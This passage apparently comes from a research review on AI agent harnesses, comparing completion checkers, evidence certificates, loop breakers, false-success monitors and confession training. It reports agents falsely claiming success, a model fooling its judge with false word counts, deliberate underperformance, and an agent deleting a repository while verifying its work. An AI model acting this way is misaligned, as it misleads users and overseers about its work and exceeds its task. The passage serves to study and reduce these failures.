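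The difference between the two models comes from how often the first edit was right. Among runs that reached a correct version at some point, the first edit was right in 82% of runs for Qwen3-Coder in the first setting and 48% for Laguna in the second. Checking after the first edit wastes steps if the edit was right, but gives the agent a chance to find and repair the mistake if it was wrong.

An agent that keeps working after its code is correct can also break it and then need to check it again. In the nine-language test, of the runs in which Laguna reached a correct version, it later broke and repaired the code in 31% and broke it and left it broken in another 8%. An agent that had learned only to check less might have stopped while the code was broken.

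## Which changes reduce both errors?

A check outside the agent can prevent false claims of success without making the agent keep working after the task is done, but only if the check is rarely wrong. The clearest evidence for this comes from small synthetic tasks. Researchers have tested most other changes on only one of the two errors.

| Change | False claims of success | Working on after the task is done |
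|---|---|---|
| A program checks the evidence for each answer | Measured | Measured |
| A program checks the work after each attempt | Measured | Measured only as how often the program rejects good work |
| The agent tracks success criteria and a second model confirms them | Measured | Not measured |
| The harness interrupts repeated actions | Not measured | Measured only for actions that aren't working |
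| A monitor flags suspicious runs | Measured | Not measured |
| Training rewards an honest account separately | Measured for broken instructions and similar misbehavior | Not measured |

### How an outside check works

With an outside completion check, the harness treats the agent's final report as a request to stop:

1. The agent reports that it has finished.
2. The harness pauses the run and calls a checker, which may be a program or another language model.
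3. The checker examines the work, ideally without relying on the agent's account of it.
4. If the checker accepts the work, the harness ends the run and passes the report to the user.
5. If the checker rejects it, the harness sends the reasons to the agent, which continues until the checker accepts or the budget runs out.

The checker can accept failed work, which gives the user a false report of success. It can also reject finished work and send the agent back, where it may undo what it did, change something nobody asked it to touch, or run out of budget without a final report. A checker that often rejects finished work can therefore cause missed stops in an agent that would have stopped at the right time.

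Language models acting as checkers often accept work they should reject. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents working in teams, they accepted 49.4% of incomplete work and rejected 6.6% of valid work.

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker for customer-service tasks rejected 83 of 137 failed retail runs (61%) but also 16 of 92 successful ones (17%). In airline tasks, it rejected 25 of 41 failed runs and 7 of 17 successful ones. The retail checker reduced accepted false claims of success from 57% of runs to 21%. But agents completed about as many tasks with the checker as without it (40% compared with 38%), so it mainly withheld bad results.

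Switching to a different checking model may reduce one error but increase the other. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 in one checker removed about 78 false acceptances per pass through the test set and added 44 false rejections. In another checker, the same replacement removed 27 false acceptances and added 238 false rejections.

Retries also affect both errors. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, and its verdicts are independent. If an agent fails four times, there is a 34% chance that the checker accepts at least one of those attempts. If the checker also wrongly rejects 20% of finished attempts, the chance that it rejects four in a row is only 0.16%, so retries should be enough to get finished work accepted.

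False rejections tend to repeat. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by language models. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, good or bad. An agent with such a checker can't get its work accepted, however many attempts it makes.

False acceptances can still lower success more than false rejections. *RoboStep* (2026) added artificial errors to the checks used to train simulated robots. Success fell from 94.0% to 21.8% when the checks wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished steps, and to 66.0% when they wrongly rejected 30% of finished steps. The robot could retry a step after a wrong rejection, but it moved on to the next step after a wrong acceptance.

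### Sending the agent back to look again

Some harnesses prompt the agent to recheck its work whenever it tries to finish. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with others using seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In three of the designs, the harness rejected the agent's attempt to finish and prompted it to continue. This was a false rejection when the agent had already succeeded. Average accuracy still rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 4 to 6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the extra work repaired more solutions than it broke. But these designs cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the ordinary harness, and one of them lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 4.8 points.

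A separate critic did at least as well for much less money. The critic was another model that started in a fresh context, ran its own checks and returned its findings. In two of the four designs, it also received the record of the agent's run. Average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at no more than 1.25 times the ordinary cost.

Zhang and colleagues measured solved tasks and cost, so their averages don't show how many false successes the critic caught or how often it sent a finished agent back to work. One of their cases shows how checking can cause harm. Qwen3.7-Max, told to verify its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed a part the task required, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

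### Requiring evidence for each answer

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a stricter check on both errors. The agent may finish only if it submits a certificate that links each required answer to the tool results behind it. A program checks that those results exist, came from successful calls and concern the right item and dates, then recalculates the answer. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the agent has to continue.

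The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to look up, combine and compare records in small artificial databases. It started each task twice, once with the work finished and once with it unfinished. The table compares the evidence check with an existing stopping controller and with a language-model critic that read the whole run.

| Method | Stopped without support (66 unfinished starts) | Wrongly continued (66 finished starts) | Completed with evidence (all 132) |
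|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language-model critic | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The evidence check eliminated premature stops without making any finished agent continue. The critic made both errors. The evidence check needed an average of 0.9 more decisions and about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

These tasks suit the method unusually well. Someone has to specify in advance which answers the task requires and how the agent may calculate them, which is easy for a database query and much harder for a request to improve a website. Most of the faults in the test were also ones the check was designed to catch. The certificate can't show that the tool results were true, and the check couldn't make the agent finish the work. Judging by the figures, the agent appears to have completed only about half of the runs that started unfinished,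 within a limit of four decisions.

A written stopping rule can sometimes have a similar effect without a separate checker. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents must halt an analysis if an earlier stage has failed and otherwise continue. Stating the rules in the prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 25 points, to 44%, on cases where it should halt, and left its accuracy on the other cases essentially unchanged. But the same prompt made a second model halt more analyses that it should have continued.

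### Checking the screen before stopping

Agents that operate desktop programs often have only the screen as evidence. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a harness that gives these agents a completion check and a loop breaker.

At the start, the agent writes one to three success criteria that it can check on the screen. It updates them at every step and may ask to stop only when it has visible evidence that all of them are met. A second call to the same model then compares the original request with the current screen and recent actions. This call is instructed to reject the work if anything is uncertain, in order to reduce false acceptances even though it causes more false rejections.

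In one run, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. The check rejected its first claim of success because the numbers were still gray. The agent found a second slide template and changed it too, but the check rejected its next claim because the agent hadn't saved the file. After the agent saved the file, the check accepted its claim.

Han and colleagues measured the completion check's separate effect by removing it on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026.

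| Model and step budget | False claims without the check | False claims with it | Success without the check | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 | 91 | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 98 | 86 | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 | 100 | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 | 72 | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 | 28 | About 54% | 43.2% |

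The check reduced false claims in every setting, but with Gemini on short budgets it also reduced success. At 50 steps, Gemini made 25 fewer false claims, while failures without a false claim rose from about 24 to about 65. On a Windows benchmark, Gemini with the same budget scored 60.4% with the check and 51.3% without it, so the effect on success also depends on the tasks.

Even with the check, 92% of Sonnet's failures and 86% of Gemini's at 100 steps ended in a false claim. The second call uses the same model and much of the same evidence, so it may miss the same things. A file can also contain errors that don't show on the screen.

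On a subset of 60 tasks, adding only the completion check to a simpler harness raised Gemini's average from 16.8 actions per run to 27.3. Some of the extra actions must have finished incomplete work, because the success rate rose slightly. Others may have come after the check wrongly rejected finished work, but Han and colleagues don't count these false rejections.

The loop breaker addresses wasted steps. If the agent takes the same action twice with no visible change, it has to try another method, such as a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times without progress, it has to change its strategy. Another model call reads the recent steps and can trigger a change.

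With a 100-step budget, the loop breaker reduced the share of steps spent in loops from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet and from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini. It raised Gemini's success rate by 1.8 points and left Sonnet's almost unchanged. With a 15-step budget, it lowered Gemini's success rate by about 6 points, because changing strategy used up steps that the agent needed.

These are mostly loops of failing actions, so the result doesn't show that the loop breaker prevents missed stops. The agent that kept adding sheets to an Excel workbook changed the screen with every click, so the rule about actions that cause no visible change wouldn't have stopped it.

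VLAA-GUI achieved its best overall score, 77.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6. The full system combines these parts with others, including an online search tool, so the score can't show what either part contributed.

### Limiting attempts and checking each one

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a checking program that the agent can't edit, instead of the agent itself, to decide when a job is done. The program examines the files after each attempt. If it accepts them, the harness marks the job done; otherwise the agent tries again, up to a fixed limit. The harness also halts the job after several attempts without progress.

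They prove two properties of this design. The first is that a run always ends. For a project made up of several jobs, where a later failure can send the agent back to an earlier job, the total number of attempts is at most:

(R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

Here mᵥ is the attempt limit for job v, and R is the number of times the project may go back. With three jobs, a limit of four attempts each, and R = 2, the agent can make at most 36 attempts.

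The proof assumes that each call to the agent or checker ends, that the project isn't waiting for a person's approval, and that R is a single limit for the whole project. If each job had its own limit on reopening finished work, two jobs could keep sending each other back forever.

The second property is that the harness never marks a project done without a recorded acceptance for every job, regardless of what the agent claims. But the proof shows only that the checker accepted the work, and the checker may be wrong.

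Here, a false rejection makes the agent keep revising finished work until it reaches the attempt limit, and the harness then reports that the job halted without success. The user gets an underclaim instead of the missed stop that an ordinary harness would produce. The limit prevents endless work but still allows unnecessary attempts.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checkers by altering work the checkers had accepted, so that the right verdict was known in advance. The work came from a catalogue of 69 jobs in areas such as law, finance and software. The tests exposed 47 defects in the checkers. One accounting check accepted an empty ledger because its debits and credits were both zero and therefore equal.

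The repaired checkers rejected all 209 damaged versions, but the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs. When tested on a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content, the checkers accepted 14 of 60 versions (23%). One of these was a data-processing agreement with every required heading and no text beneath them.

The checkers rejected none of the 62 harmless edits in the first test and none of the 35 in the second. With samples this small, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 6% in the first test and 10% in the second. These edits were also easier to judge than a correct solution that looks nothing like the one the checker's author expected.

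Adding a language model as a second checker can't remove this tradeoff. If both checkers have to accept, the second can only turn acceptances into rejections. It can block some false acceptances, but it can also add false rejections and can't correct those the first checker made.

The design has had little testing with real agents. Four agents each did four jobs, and all 16 runs passed on the first attempt, so none of them tested what happens after a rejection. In an earlier trial, a misconfigured agent reported success without changing the files that the checker read. The checker rejected all four attempts and the harness halted the run. This prevented a false success, but the agent still wrongly treated the work as finished.

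### Flagging suspicious runs

A monitor can check finished runs for false successes and pass suspicious runs to a person. In the customer-service runs described earlier, Advani compared language-model judges with a simple text classifier. The classifier learns from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success.

When each monitor flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

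Those figures exaggerate the difference. The published precision and catch rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs given to the classifier but about 45% of those given to the judge. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes.

A fairer measure is how often a monitor rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier still did better on this measure, scoring 83% on tasks that weren't in its training data, while no judge scored above 64%.

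Confident endings misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs that ended with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that ended by admitting failure, regardless of the outcome. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 58% to 64%. In AppWorld, where runs had no closing message, the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data.

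The classifier also relies on surface patterns, but it learned them from runs with known outcomes, so it performs worse in new settings. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 69%. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind raised the score to between 79% and 83%. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both kinds of monitor in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

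Advani tested the classifier only on false success. A harness that used it as a completion check at the 10% flag rate would let through 28% of false successes and send back about 5% of successful runs. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

Training could also make the agent's report more reliable, but ordinary rewards often don't depend on whether the report is accurate. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. The agent acknowledged the failure in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. In both runs, it later got permission, delivered the clips, and received the full reward.

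Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the task and the report separately. They warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims would encourage agents to leave things out. They haven't tested whether separate scoring improves honesty without reducing progress on the task.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest tested method. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is prompted in a further message for a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

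A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get more for admitting what it did. This avoids a problem with rewarding admissions of failure in the final report, where too large a reward can make giving up worthwhile.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The total includes responses where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehavior.

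*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that confessions work because admitting a known fault is usually easier than inventing a convincing denial. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and a weak model judged both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of these failures.

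After training, the model more often admitted that its misbehavior had made it fail an objective, but its confessions changed little when it hadn't misbehaved. This suggests that training didn't just make it readier to confess. The result was the opposite in a test of deliberate underperformance, where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a high score.

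Most missed confessions came from confusion or unnoticed mistakes. Confessions would therefore do little for a coding agent that trusts its own incomplete tests and believes it has finished. They should help more with agents that notice a problem but leave it out of the final report.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) later trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool during the run when it secretly misbehaved. This reduced undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. The training targets deliberate misconduct, and an agent that has misjudged its work has no misconduct to report.

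None of these experiments measured whether agents stop at the right time. A confession comes after the answer, and Barak and colleagues describe it as a way to report misbehavior, not prevent it. A harness could require a confession before accepting the final report and send the agent back to work if the agent admitted the task was unfinished. This might turn some false successes into completed tasks, but an agent that confessed by mistake would have to keep working after it had finished.
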